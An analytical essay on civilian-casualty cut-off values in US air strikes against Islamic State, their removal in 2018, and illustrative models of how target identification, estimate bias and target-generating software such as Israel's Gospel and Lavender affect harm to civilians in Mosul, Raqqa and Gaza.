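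According to Gersten, when an estimate exceeded the cut-off, the strike commander officially had to appeal to a higher authority, which might be the head of the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the Defense Secretary or even the President. In practice, Gersten would tell MacFarland that a strike needed a value of 14 or 15. MacFarland eventually told him to call Central Command instead. Gersten would then wake its commander, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night, and "100 times out of 100" Austin replied, "Gunz, do what you see best."

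On this evidence, the referral still took place but had stopped working as a check. That conclusion is tentative, because "100 times out of 100" is a figure of speech and Gersten may have called only about strikes that were easy to justify. Gersten also said that a proper discussion could take hours when there was time for one. But a senior officer who answers a night-time call about a fleeting target can rely on little except the caller's judgement, so the call offers few of the benefits that the Quebec experts saw in moving a decision to a higher level.

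Pentagon spokesman Jeff Davis denied any relaxation, saying in a statement carried by i360Gov that "those standards have not changed" and that delegating authority only "makes us faster and more agile". This is consistent with the anonymous officials' account if "standards" means the law and the aim of minimising harm, which had stayed the same. Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman in Baghdad, also told reporters that delegation had not led to more civilian casualties. That was hard to know, because the military at the time acknowledged 26 civilians killed or wounded by accident in a campaign of more than 40,000 bombs, and a senior defence official told Military Times that the real toll was almost certainly higher.

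### The directive of December 2016

Until the battle for Mosul, US advisers had to request air strikes in support of Iraqi troops through a strike cell, a command centre that vetted the requests. According to The Washington Times (2017), Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, MacFarland's successor, changed this in a directive of 26 December 2016. Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Browning, a US adviser, as saying that advisers with Iraqi brigades could now deliver air strikes and artillery fire directly. Previously, he said, a request "would have gone through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". The coalition's spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, confirmed that the directive had adjusted the rules of engagement and that some troops could now call in strikes without a strike cell. A further directive followed early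 in 2017.

The Pentagon nevertheless maintained that its rules of engagement had not changed, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*, which also reported Dorrian's statement. The Pentagon may have been referring to the conditions under which troops may use force, and Dorrian to the procedure for getting a strike. None of these reports mentions a cut-off value. Defense Daily writes that the zero standard for most targets lasted until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016, but gives no new number.

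Advisers who could call in strikes under the directive did not necessarily have the power to approve them, and at least some approvals remained with a general. On 17 March 2017, nearly three months after the directive, a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers, and more than 100 civilians died. Brigadier General John Richardson approved the strike at a base in Erbil.

The Mosul strike also shows that a cut-off value does little if the casualty estimate is wrong. According to the US investigation, the 558-pound bomb set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had planted in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the previous two days, and Richardson did not know that civilians were sheltering there. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had known. Defense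 Daily cites conflicting documents on whether the information passed to Central Command before the strike showed a high risk to civilians. If planners expected no civilians to be inside, a cut-off of zero would have allowed the strike, just as a cut-off of 30 would.

Civilian deaths rose sharply from March 2017. TIME cites an estimate by the monitoring group Airwars that US-led strikes killed as many as 1,062 civilians in Iraq and Syria that August. TIME links the rise to President Trump, who took office in January and let the Pentagon make key decisions on the use of force without his approval. But the delegation to MacFarland and the December directive both came before the inauguration, the delegation by more than a year. Townsend blamed Islamic State for putting civilians in danger and said the coalition could have done nothing more to protect them in Mosul.

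Delegation probably contributed to the rise, but its share is unknown because the fighting also changed. By 2017 the coalition was attacking two large cities full of trapped residents. A RAND study of the battle for Raqqa, described by CBS News, identifies causes largely unrelated to who approved strikes. The coalition encircled the city, which drove the fighters further in and prevented safe corridors for residents. It kept few of its own troops on the ground, so it lacked reliable information for telling fighters from civilians. It also depended on a partner force with too little training in limiting harm.

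### What the Pentagon removed in 2018

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it had eliminated the cut-off value from the method for estimating casualties in CJCSI 3160.01C, the classified successor to the 2015 instruction. "We stopped using them in 2018," the spokesman Mike Howard wrote, "because we did not find them to be either effective or useful." Howard treated ending their use and removing them from doctrine as one decision. The Pentagon presented the change as a lesson from the campaign against Islamic State.

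The main published manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), does not record the change. It is dated 28 September and lists the new instruction among its references, so the instruction existed by then. Its summary of changes does not mention cut-off values, and its list of abbreviations has no entry for them. The 2013 edition did not list the term either, so a reader comparing the two would have found no sign that the limit had been removed. The removal attracted little attention until Defense Daily wrote about it in 2021.

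It is unclear what replaced the cut-off value as a trigger for referring strikes to senior officials. Under the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated every target with an estimate above the cut-off value as "sensitive" and sent it through a separate review. That trigger no longer exists, and its replacement, if there is one, is classified. The review itself remained, since the 2018 manual still lists the instruction that governs it. A target could also be sensitive for other reasons, including political consequences, so some risky strikes presumably still went to senior officials. The rules for a particular operation may still contain a cut-off value, since removing it from the estimation method would not in itself prevent a Defense Secretary from setting one.

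Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who advised the Dutch organisation PAX on military matters, told Defense Daily that "civilian harm mitigation" had replaced the cut-off value. He meant a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and compensation, with the lessons fed back into training. This covers far more than a cut-off, but his description includes no level of expected harm at which a commander must stop and ask for approval.

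The Pentagon also did not explain how it knew that cut-off values were ineffective. In the same exchange, Howard wrote that producing statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties was generally impractical, because so many other factors affect the outcome. The same difficulty applies to cut-off values, although they are rules rather than software. The judgment that they were "not effective" may therefore reflect commanders' experience rather than a measurement.

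### The debate about bringing it back

In 2021, as the Pentagon worked on a new department-wide instruction on civilian harm, its officials and outside advocates discussed whether to restore the cut-off value or adopt a non-numerical way of gauging the risk to civilians. The Pentagon hoped to finish the instruction by the end of that year. Austin, who according to Gersten had approved every request to exceed the cut-off, was now Defense Secretary and would take part in the decision.

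Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, expected little from the instruction. She predicted that it would mostly cover investigations and payments to victims, and would leave open how planners should take civilians into account at the start of a war. The final text, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), is dated 21 December 2023, about two years later than planned and after a broader civilian-harm plan in 2022. The Pentagon has not announced that it will bring back the cut-off value, so the debate seems to have ended without reversing the 2018 decision.

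### An allowance or a fixed point

One objection to cut-off values is that staff may treat them as allowances. If the limit is ten, they may stop looking for a less harmful option once the estimate falls to nine. Gersten's story of the conference supports this objection, as does officials' description in 2016 of areas where up to ten civilian casualties were "permitted". But this evidence covers what the number was for and how people spoke about it, not how staff planned strikes.

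The estimates themselves would be better evidence. If staff planned up to the limit, many estimates should lie just below it and few just above. Even that pattern would be ambiguous, because an analyst could lower an estimate from 12 to 9 by choosing a smaller bomb, which is how the method is meant to be used, or misuse it by assuming that three residents have left. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing estimates with actual deaths, which the Pentagon apparently never did. Garlasco told Defense Daily that ground investigations in Afghanistan, which could have supplied the figures, ended in 2015.

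Garlasco objects instead that a limit is useless if nobody can trust the estimate that staff compare with it. When Garlasco worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, planners used old census figures to judge how many Iraqis lived near a target, so they compared a limit of 30 with an estimate based on poor data. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to any rule that depends on an estimate, including the proportionality assessment that remained after 2018.

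David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the cut-off value of zero went far beyond what the law required and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His criticism assumes that the limit restrained strikes, and there is some evidence that it did. In 2014, commanders knew of seven buildings in Raqqa that Islamic State used as headquarters. A former officer told Military Times that commanders left the buildings alone because destroying them would have hurt people nearby. Deptula gave no figures to show whether sparing the buildings led to more or fewer civilian deaths overall.

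Holewinski defended the cut-off value as a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what harm is acceptable before an operation begins. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, argued that air forces are too far removed from the people below and need such checks. He also told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower values lead to less harm. The rise in deaths in 2017 fits that claim, but also fits the other explanations for what happened in Mosul and Raqqa.

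Evidence from Afghanistan gives somewhat better support for limits in general. In *Compilation of Military Policy and Practice*, a 2017 United Nations survey, Bagshaw describes orders for NATO-led forces there to use the least destructive force that would achieve their purpose, and credits such policies with reducing harm. Bagshaw also recommends requiring higher approval for explosive weapons in populated areas, partly because a senior command can bring in more surveillance. These findings favour restrictions and referral to a higher command, both of which a force can have without a casualty number. However, they suggest that the Pentagon lost a useful safeguard if it removed the number without setting another fixed trigger for referral.

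Defenders also argue that a number gives outsiders something to audit, but this was only partly true before 2018 because the values were secret. An investigator with the right clearance could check whether a commander had exceeded the cut-off without permission, but the public depended on leaks. Because of leaks, reporters could ask in 2016 why an allowance had risen to ten, and the Pentagon had to answer.

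Auditors also need records of actual harm, and those are weak. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment that Congress required and that RAND carried out with the research group CNA, found that outside estimates of civilian deaths were often far higher than official ones. The Pentagon treated its investigations as unrelated events and did not share the results widely. It was also not organised to track trends in civilian casualties, which is necessary to find out whether dropping the cut-off value in 2018 made a difference.

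## Why accurate identification of a target does not limit harm to bystanders

Some civilians die because a force mistakes them for fighters, and others die because they are near a correctly identified fighter. Better identification prevents mistakes, but it does much less to protect people nearby. A small model shows how much less, and when the mistakes matter more. Its numbers are all invented, and it assumes that a strike always kills the person it is aimed at.

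Let p be the probability that this person is a lawful target, and b the number of bystanders whom the strike kills on average. Expected civilian deaths are then

b + (1 − p)

because the person aimed at is one more civilian death if the identification is wrong. The expected military advantage is p × V, where V is the value of killing a real target.

Suppose a strike is expected to kill eight bystanders as well as the person targeted, who is a civilian if misidentified. If the probability of correct identification rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the risk of mistaken identity falls by 90 percent, but expected civilian deaths fall only from 8.10 to 8.01, or about 1 percent. The expected military advantage rises by 10 percent, from 0.90V to 0.99V, where V is the advantage of killing the intended target. Better identification therefore strengthens the case for this strike more than it reduces the expected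 harm. A commander who would accept ten civilian deaths for a certain gain of V would accept 9 when the probability is 0.90 and 9.9 when it is 0.99.

The legal literature has a close precedent in Schmitt and Schauss's formula for proportionality. They multiply the harm to each civilian by its probability, add up the results, and compare the sum with the value of the desired effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it. The chance of a correct identification is one component of that last probability, so it affects only the military side of the comparison. They assess the risk of hitting the wrong person in a separate formula, whereas the model here adds the harm from misidentification to the harm to bystanders. They add in a footnote that when the attacker is completely certain about the target, the risk of misidentification drops out and proportionality becomes the key issue.

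Some lawyers would object to using expected values. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would count harm in full if the attacker reasonably expects it and not at all if it is merely speculative. If there is a 40 percent chance that 20 people are sheltering in a basement, the model counts eight deaths, while these experts would count either 20 or none. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority, who would take the probability into account. On both views, the number of people in the basement does not depend on how sure the attacker is about the man upstairs.

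The 1 percent figure understates the benefit of better identification in one respect, because a force that discovers a mistake can cancel the strike. Suppose a force has 100 candidate targets, of whom ten are really civilians, and each strike would kill eight bystanders. If the force strikes them all, 810 civilians die. If better software reveals nine of the ten mistakes and the force cancels those strikes, 729 die, because the bystanders around those nine also survive. But if the force uses the nine spare bombs on other suspects, identified just as reliably, the total rises to about 801, so most of the benefit comes from carrying out fewer strikes.

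### The same man in two places

Planners often choose where and when to attack someone, and the place affects both p and b. The suspect in the model spends part of the day in the open and the night at home with his family and neighbours.

| Place | p | b | Expected civilian deaths | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.80V |
| At home at night | 0.95 | 8 | 8.05 | 0.95V |

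A target can easily be identified with more certainty at home, since an address, or a phone that stays in one building overnight, is better evidence than a figure on a road. A planner or program that ranks opportunities by p will therefore choose the home, as Israeli forces reportedly often did in Gaza, and will kill nearly seven times as many civilians as a strike on the road would. The extra 0.15V of advantage justifies the 6.85 additional civilian deaths only if killing this man is worth at least about 46 civilian deaths, which few people would claim for an ordinary fighter.

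A cut-off of 10 permits both strikes, so the choice between them depends on the ranking. With a cut-off of 5, the strike on the home needs higher approval. A minimum standard of identification can increase the danger to civilians, even though it sounds like a protection for them. If the force requires p to be at least 0.90, it rules out the strike in the open and leaves only the strike on the home.

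A policy can avoid this by also setting a standard for harm to bystanders. Schmitt and Schauss cite the 2013 US rules for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, which required "near certainty" about the target and near certainty that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. The strike on the home would fail the second requirement no matter how sure the analysts were about the man.

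The law also discourages ranking by p alone. Attackers must take feasible precautions, and when they can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires them to select the one that endangers civilians least. Article 57(3) fits this case imperfectly because the choice is between two moments to attack one man. The United States also does not accept the paragraph as customary law.

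The table also leaves out the risk of losing the target by waiting. If there is only an even chance of finding the man in the open later, waiting yields an expected advantage of 0.40V and 0.60 expected deaths. Striking the home then adds 0.55V of expected advantage and 7.45 expected deaths, and the break-even value of the target falls from 46 civilian deaths to about 14. An urgent threat can therefore change the comparison far more than a small gain in certainty can.

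### How a cut-off selects underestimates

So far the model has used a known value of b, but planners have only an estimate of casualties. Estimates that are too low are disproportionately likely to pass a cut-off.

Suppose staff propose 800 strikes. Half would kill 8 civilians each and the other half 16. In a quarter of cases, at random, staff miss half of the people present and so estimate half the true number of deaths. With a cut-off of 10 estimated deaths, all 400 of the less harmful strikes pass. So do 100 of the more harmful ones, because their estimates are 8 instead of 16.

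The 500 approved strikes were estimated to kill 7.2 civilians each but kill 9.6 on average. One in five exceeds the limit, and no one can tell which ones from the paperwork. The cut-off does reduce the average, which would have been 12 across all 800 strikes. But it saves fewer people than the estimates suggest, and it would do no better if the force had identified every target with certainty.

Decision theorists know this problem from investment and planning. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect the result to be worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. This is because choosing by estimate favours overrated options as well as good ones. Marks (2013) extended the result in *The Satisficer's Curse* to any uncertain prospect chosen because its estimate passes a threshold. A casualty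 cut-off is closer to this second case, except that estimates pass by being low.

The estimates for the 800 candidate strikes are also biased before any selection, because staff in the example never overestimate. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2021) separates this kind of systematic bias from the effect of selection. In the example, the estimates are 12.5 percent too low across all 800 candidates and 25 percent too low among the approved strikes, so selection doubles the error.

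Selection alone can cause the problem. Suppose instead that staff are right half the time, miss eight people in a quarter of cases, and count eight who are not there in another quarter. The estimates are now correct on average. A cut-off of 10 allows 400 of the 800 strikes. The estimates for those strikes average 6 deaths, but the true average is 10. The overestimates are among the rejected strikes, so nobody will discover them.

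Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate according to how similar cases turned out. In the first version of the example, an estimate of 8 would become 10, because a quarter of the strikes with that estimate actually kill 16. This correction requires records that compare estimates with deaths. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study for CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski confirmed that nobody calibrates the models this way.

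A mistaken assumption can make an estimate of civilian harm too low, as one US strike shows. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) draws on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In March 2016, officers considered bombing a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of west Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby. The officers classed them as passers-by and decided that striking at night would reduce the danger. One participant objected that the children probably lived in or beside the compound, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead. The military later accepted as credible a report that ten children had died, and The New York Times found that the strike had killed 21 members of one family.

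### Working on the estimate until it passes

The 800-strike example assumes that errors are random and that staff estimate each strike once. Both assumptions may fail when staff are under pressure to get a strike approved. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their goal.

In June 2015, for example, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in an operation that the US military had planned. The planners expected no civilian deaths and recorded a shed as the nearest civilian object of concern. The explosion ripped through an industrial district and killed as many as 70 civilians. The military had not known that displaced families were living around the district.

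According to Hathaway and Khan, the US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target just to make the CDE ...". The officer called the practice standard in that campaign. Another specialist said that those who requested strikes commonly wanted both a building completely destroyed and a "low" estimate.

The force had apparently identified the factory in Hawija correctly, but much of the danger to bystanders came from explosives inside it. Choosing a smaller bomb to protect the neighbours is a proper use of the US method. However, the method leaves secondary explosions out of the estimate, so staff could lower the number without reducing that danger. Hathaway and Khan add that this way of working lets everyone feel blameless, since the analyst can cite the commander's demand for a low figure and the commander can cite the figure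 itself.

Repeated attempts weaken a cut-off even if everyone is honest. In the first version of the example, a strike that would kill 16 people has a one in four chance of passing. If staff analyse it four times with slightly different weapons or aim points, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent. This calculation does not account for the possibility that some of those changes would save lives.

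Software makes it easy to generate more options. Suppose several options are equally harmful and the estimates of their harm have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the lowest of three estimates will be too low by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the lowest of thirty by about two. A planner who asks a program for the least harmful of thirty options may well get a better option than a planner who compares three, but should trust the estimate of its harm less.

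### Rare fighters and false alarms

Software that searches a whole population for fighters can also flag many civilians even when it is accurate, because most people are not fighters. Suppose there are 30,000 fighters among 1,000,000 adults, and the software flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians. It classifies almost 99 percent of adults correctly, but it flags 9,700 civilians along with 27,000 fighters. About 26 percent of the 36,700 people on its list are civilians.

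The share of flagged people who are fighters depends on how common fighters are. If half of the fighters die or leave and the software stays the same, that share falls to about 58 percent. A test result from early in a war can therefore overstate how reliable the list is later.

An identification score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance only if someone has checked that nine out of ten people with that score were correctly identified. The software may also be designed to identify something other than lawful targets. The ICRC holds that members of an armed group lose civilian protection only if they have a continuous combat function, so a score for membership alone would overstate the chance that the group's clerks and cooks are lawful targets.

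Human review can raise p before a strike if the reviewers have independent evidence and time to use it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) warns that people tend to defer to a machine even when their job is to correct it. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. The ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew fired although other data contradicted that label.

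A commander who wants more targets can lower the score at which the software flags someone. The table below compares three thresholds for the same population. Its last two columns assume that the force strikes everyone on the list and that each strike kills one bystander. No force would do exactly that, but the pattern is the same if it strikes a random sample of the list.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are fighters | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per fighter killed |
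|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (finds 70% of fighters, flags 0.1% of civilians) | 21,000 | 970 | 96% | 22,940 | 1.1 |
| Middle (90%, 1%) | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% | 46,400 | 1.7 |
| Low (95%, 3%) | 28,500 | 29,100 | 49% | 86,700 | 3.0 |

The last step, from the middle threshold to the low one, is worse than the averages indicate. It adds 20,900 people to the list, of whom only 1,500, or 7 percent, are fighters. It also leads to 40,300 more civilian deaths, about 27 for each additional fighter.

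A cut-off on the casualty estimate for each strike does not prevent any of this. Each strike has an estimate of 1, so even a cut-off of 1 allows them all. The estimates leave out civilians whom the software has wrongly flagged, because the planners count them as targets. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone therefore leads to more strikes and more mistakes, while the estimate for each strike stays the same. Only a cumulative cap, or a limit on the threshold itself, would limit the increase.

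The low threshold is also hard to defend legally if the extra fighters are mostly junior. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the more valuable a target is, the more doubt an attacker may tolerate, so doubt acceptable when attacking an important commander might rule out an attack on a low-level fighter. A force that lowers a single threshold for everyone ignores this difference.

In practice, b may also rise with the number of strikes, because the means of protecting civilians are scarce. Hathaway and Khan report that the battles for Mosul and Raqqa moved so fast that there were too few surveillance drones, and crews could record only limited footage before and after strikes. In a November 2016 strike on a vehicle in Mosul, the military used larger munitions than it needed in order to save its less destructive ones for later, and did not notice two civilian cars passing the target. Crootof expects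 AI to add to this pressure, because it lets each operator engage more targets and spreads any error faster.

### The case that better detection saves civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski make the most detailed argument on the other side. CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, mostly from US operations. Lewis and Ilachinski write that between 2006 and 2008, forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm on the assumption that they were hitting valid targets with civilians nearby, but incidents kept increasing. Later analysis showed that in about half of the incidents the supposed target was itself civilian, and a more precise bomb does not protect civilians whom the force has mistaken for a target.

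An earlier CNA report, from 2018, describes some of these mistakes. Soldiers thought girls cutting grass with sickles were armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction similarly attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentification, but it gives no figures.

Some of these errors are narrow enough for software to catch. One is misassociation, in which a drone crew follows a fighter's vehicle, loses track of it, and then follows a civilian's by mistake. A program could warn the crew that they are now following a different vehicle. Another program could look for a red cross or red crescent on a roof, which a crew may miss when concentrating on a threat or using an infrared camera. The Australian armed forces have tested this in the field, and Lewis and Ilachinski consider the results useful.

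In one incident, a helicopter crew suspected that two people digging in a road were planting a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, moved to a different angle, and saw that the two were children. Lewis and Ilachinski think software could also prompt crews to pause and check like this when it detects certain risk factors.

Two of their other proposals concern bystanders. A program could raise an alert when someone new enters the target area, or compare the images behind a casualty estimate with the latest ones and flag changes such as extra cars beside a building. These tools would improve the estimate of b and could stop a strike on a correctly identified fighter. Their proposals are compatible with the model because most of its bad results come from software that searches for fighters, and much of the software they recommend searches for civilians instead.

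Others share their view that technology can help. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) argues that forces need better access to high-resolution video and AI, but also lists flawed thinking, poor procedures, and inadequate training and institutions as barriers. Crootof points out that fewer mistakes would also benefit the military, because strikes on the wrong people use up resources meant for real targets.

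The evidence for the problem is much stronger than the evidence for the solution. Lewis and Ilachinski mostly describe what AI could do. They document a 20 percent reduction in civilian harm in Afghanistan within a year, but it followed changes in orders and procedures after analysts studied the incidents. They also say they have not seen militaries seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and that whether this changes is "a matter of will".

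### Which error costs more lives

The air war in Iraq and Syria had a different pattern from the war in Afghanistan. Hathaway and Khan report that misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the cases the military accepted as credible. At the sites The New York Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failure to detect civilians before the strike played a part in 37 percent of incidents at those sites and nearly three quarters of the casualties. These categories overlap, and the sites reporters could reach may not be typical. But the military's figures probably understate misidentification, since the military often had little evidence beyond aerial video.

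In the same records, more than half of the credible cases involved someone who entered the target area after the weapon was on its way, but these cases accounted for only 10 percent of the casualties that the military acknowledged. An alert for new arrivals would therefore address many incidents but relatively few casualties. Detecting families inside buildings could save more people, but it is much harder to do with an overhead camera.

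The model helps to explain why the two wars differed. Its total for expected civilian deaths is the sum of two parts:

b + (1 − p) = p × b + (1 − p) × (1 + b)

The term p × b is the number of bystanders who die in strikes on real targets. The second term is the number of people who die in strikes on the wrong person, including bystanders. With p at 0.90 and b at 8, the first term is 7.2 and the second is 0.9. Perfect identification could eliminate the second term if the force cancels the mistaken strikes, but it would not change the first.

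When p is above one half, misidentification causes more deaths only if b is less than (1 − p) ÷ (2p − 1). That limit is one bystander death for every eight strikes if p is 0.90, about one for every two strikes if p is 0.74, as on the list in the earlier example, and two per strike if p is 0.60. If half or more of the supposed targets are civilians, misidentification always causes more deaths.

These conditions fit a soldier who fires at a car approaching a checkpoint, or a sniper who shoots a lone farmer, but not a bomb dropped on an apartment block. Much of the harm in Afghanistan came from encounters with few bystanders, while the coalition in Iraq and Syria fought from the air over cities. The difference between the two wars is roughly what the model would predict, but the comparison is loose because the figure of one half for Afghanistan is based on incidents and the model is based on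 deaths.

Misidentification also matters more when a force mistakes a whole group for fighters. In September 2015, analysts took two family homes in Mosul for an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because men outside opened a gate for arriving vehicles. The strike killed four civilians and injured two. If a strike kills ten people whom planners assumed were all fighters, a 10 percent chance that they were all civilians adds one expected civilian death, compared with 0.1 for a strike on one person. The planners' estimate of civilian casualties could still be zero, because they counted all ten as fighters.

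The choice of place does harm only when targets are easier to identify in crowded places. A fighter shooting from an isolated position is easy to identify and has few people nearby, so ranking by p would favour the safer strike. Underestimates of deaths matter most when errors are large, many estimates lie near the cut-off, and staff can keep trying new versions. They matter less if staff correct their estimates against known deaths.

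Better identification also no longer reduces total civilian deaths if the force carries out enough additional strikes, and how many depends heavily on b. Suppose again that p rises from 0.90 to 0.99. If one bystander dies in every ten strikes, expected civilian deaths fall from 0.20 to 0.11 per strike, and the force could carry out about 80 percent more strikes before the total returned to its old level. If eight bystanders die in each strike, two extra strikes per hundred cancel the gain.

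## Israel's casualty limits and target-generating systems in Gaza, from October 2023

From October 2023, the Israeli military combined a much higher casualty limit with software that produced targets faster than its analysts could. The fullest account of the limit is a December 2024 New York Times investigation. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, the reporters reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed over 100 soldiers and other sources, including more than 25 people involved in approving strikes. Accounts of the software come mostly from anonymous intelligence officers, and the military disputes much of what they say. But the military has confirmed that its rules for approving strikes changed after 7 October, so the dispute about the limit is over how much it rose and whether the result was lawful.

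### The order of 7 October

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military command issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier operations against Hamas, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be harmed. Some strikes could risk up to five civilians, and very few could risk ten or more.

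The order covered thousands of sites and included low-ranking Hamas members whom the military had not previously prioritised. Dawn, citing Reuters, reports that forces could attack ordinary fighters at home, among relatives and neighbours, and no longer had to wait until they were alone outside. This wider targeting depended on the higher limit, because a limit of zero or five would have ruled out many strikes on occupied family homes.

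A senior officer told The New York Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. Attackers were still inside the country, and commanders feared that Hezbollah would invade from Lebanon. The officer said the military had to carry out thousands of strikes in a short time, so senior commanders had to delegate an authority they usually kept for themselves.

A second order, issued at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, allowed strikes on military targets in Gaza to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. The command removed this cap two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes that they considered lawful. Military sources said the cap was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, whose formula for proportionality appears in the previous section, thought mid-level officers might have understood the cap as a quota.

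The daily cap of 500 endangered civilians would have been tight, since 25 strikes at the new limit of 20 would have reached it. On 2 November the military announced that its software had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald. That is about 440 targets a day, and at that pace the cap would have allowed an average of little more than one endangered civilian per target. After the command removed the cap, Gaza's Hamas-run health authorities often reported more than 500 deaths a day, but those totals do not separate civilians from fighters and may include people who died earlier.

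For senior Hamas commanders, the high command went far above 20, and on a few occasions it approved strikes that it knew could endanger more than 100 civilians. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six intelligence officers, describes two of these strikes. An officer identified as B. said planners knew they would kill over 100 civilians when they bombed Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander, on 2 December. Another source said the military authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October, although it had only an imprecise location for him. A third officer described a scale with one figure for a brigade commander and another for a battalion commander. The US used a similar sliding scale, with a cut-off of 30 for Osama bin Laden.

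The military also gave fewer warnings. In 2014 it telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and used a "roof knock", a warning shot meant to make residents leave before the real strike. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The Jerusalem Post notes that international law does not require roof knocks, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does require effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

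### How the limit changed afterwards

The accounts of what happened to the limit after the first days do not fit together neatly.

| Date | Reported rule | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Usually no civilians at risk, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Ynetnews, from The New York Times |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, with approval by mid-ranking officers | Ynetnews, from The New York Times |
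| 8 October | Up to 500 a day for all strikes together | Ynetnews, from The New York Times |
| 10 October | No daily cap | Ynetnews, from The New York Times |
| Mid-October | For junior fighters, down from 15 to 5, then up again | +972 Magazine, from one officer |
| From November | Half the previous limit for low-priority strikes | Ynetnews, from The New York Times |
| April 2024 | No more mass strikes on junior fighters at home, but "hundreds" of civilians for senior commanders | +972 Magazine, from several officers |

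Sources differ on the starting limit for strikes on junior fighters. One officer told +972 it was 20 civilian deaths, and another said 15. They may have served in different units or in different weeks. If the limit in November was 10, half the higher figure, it was still twice the five that officers had sometimes allowed before the war.

Israel tightened its casualty limits partly for reasons unrelated to protecting civilians. International outrage was growing in November, but the military also wanted to conserve munitions. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* says Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine cited American pressure. They also said that most homes in Gaza were by then damaged or destroyed and most families displaced,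 so the software that linked fighters to houses no longer worked well. Having fewer munitions and fewer houses to target would reduce these strikes even if the casualty limit stayed the same.

### How the software produced targets

The military began the war with a bank of targets it had built over years, and used it up within days. Analysts had needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and a new target-generating system produced 100 a day.

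That system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data for signs of military use, and produces coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One of its algorithms scans thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer told The Washington Post that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst has to vet each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

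According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel's outputs include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are large civilian structures that the military reportedly attacked to shock residents into pressuring Hamas. Since effects on civilian morale do not count as military advantage, attacking one of these structures is lawful only if it also has a military use.

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza an identification score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers whom The Washington Post interviewed described the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from other programs, while +972's sources treated it as separate from Lavender, with the Gospel marking buildings and Lavender marking people.

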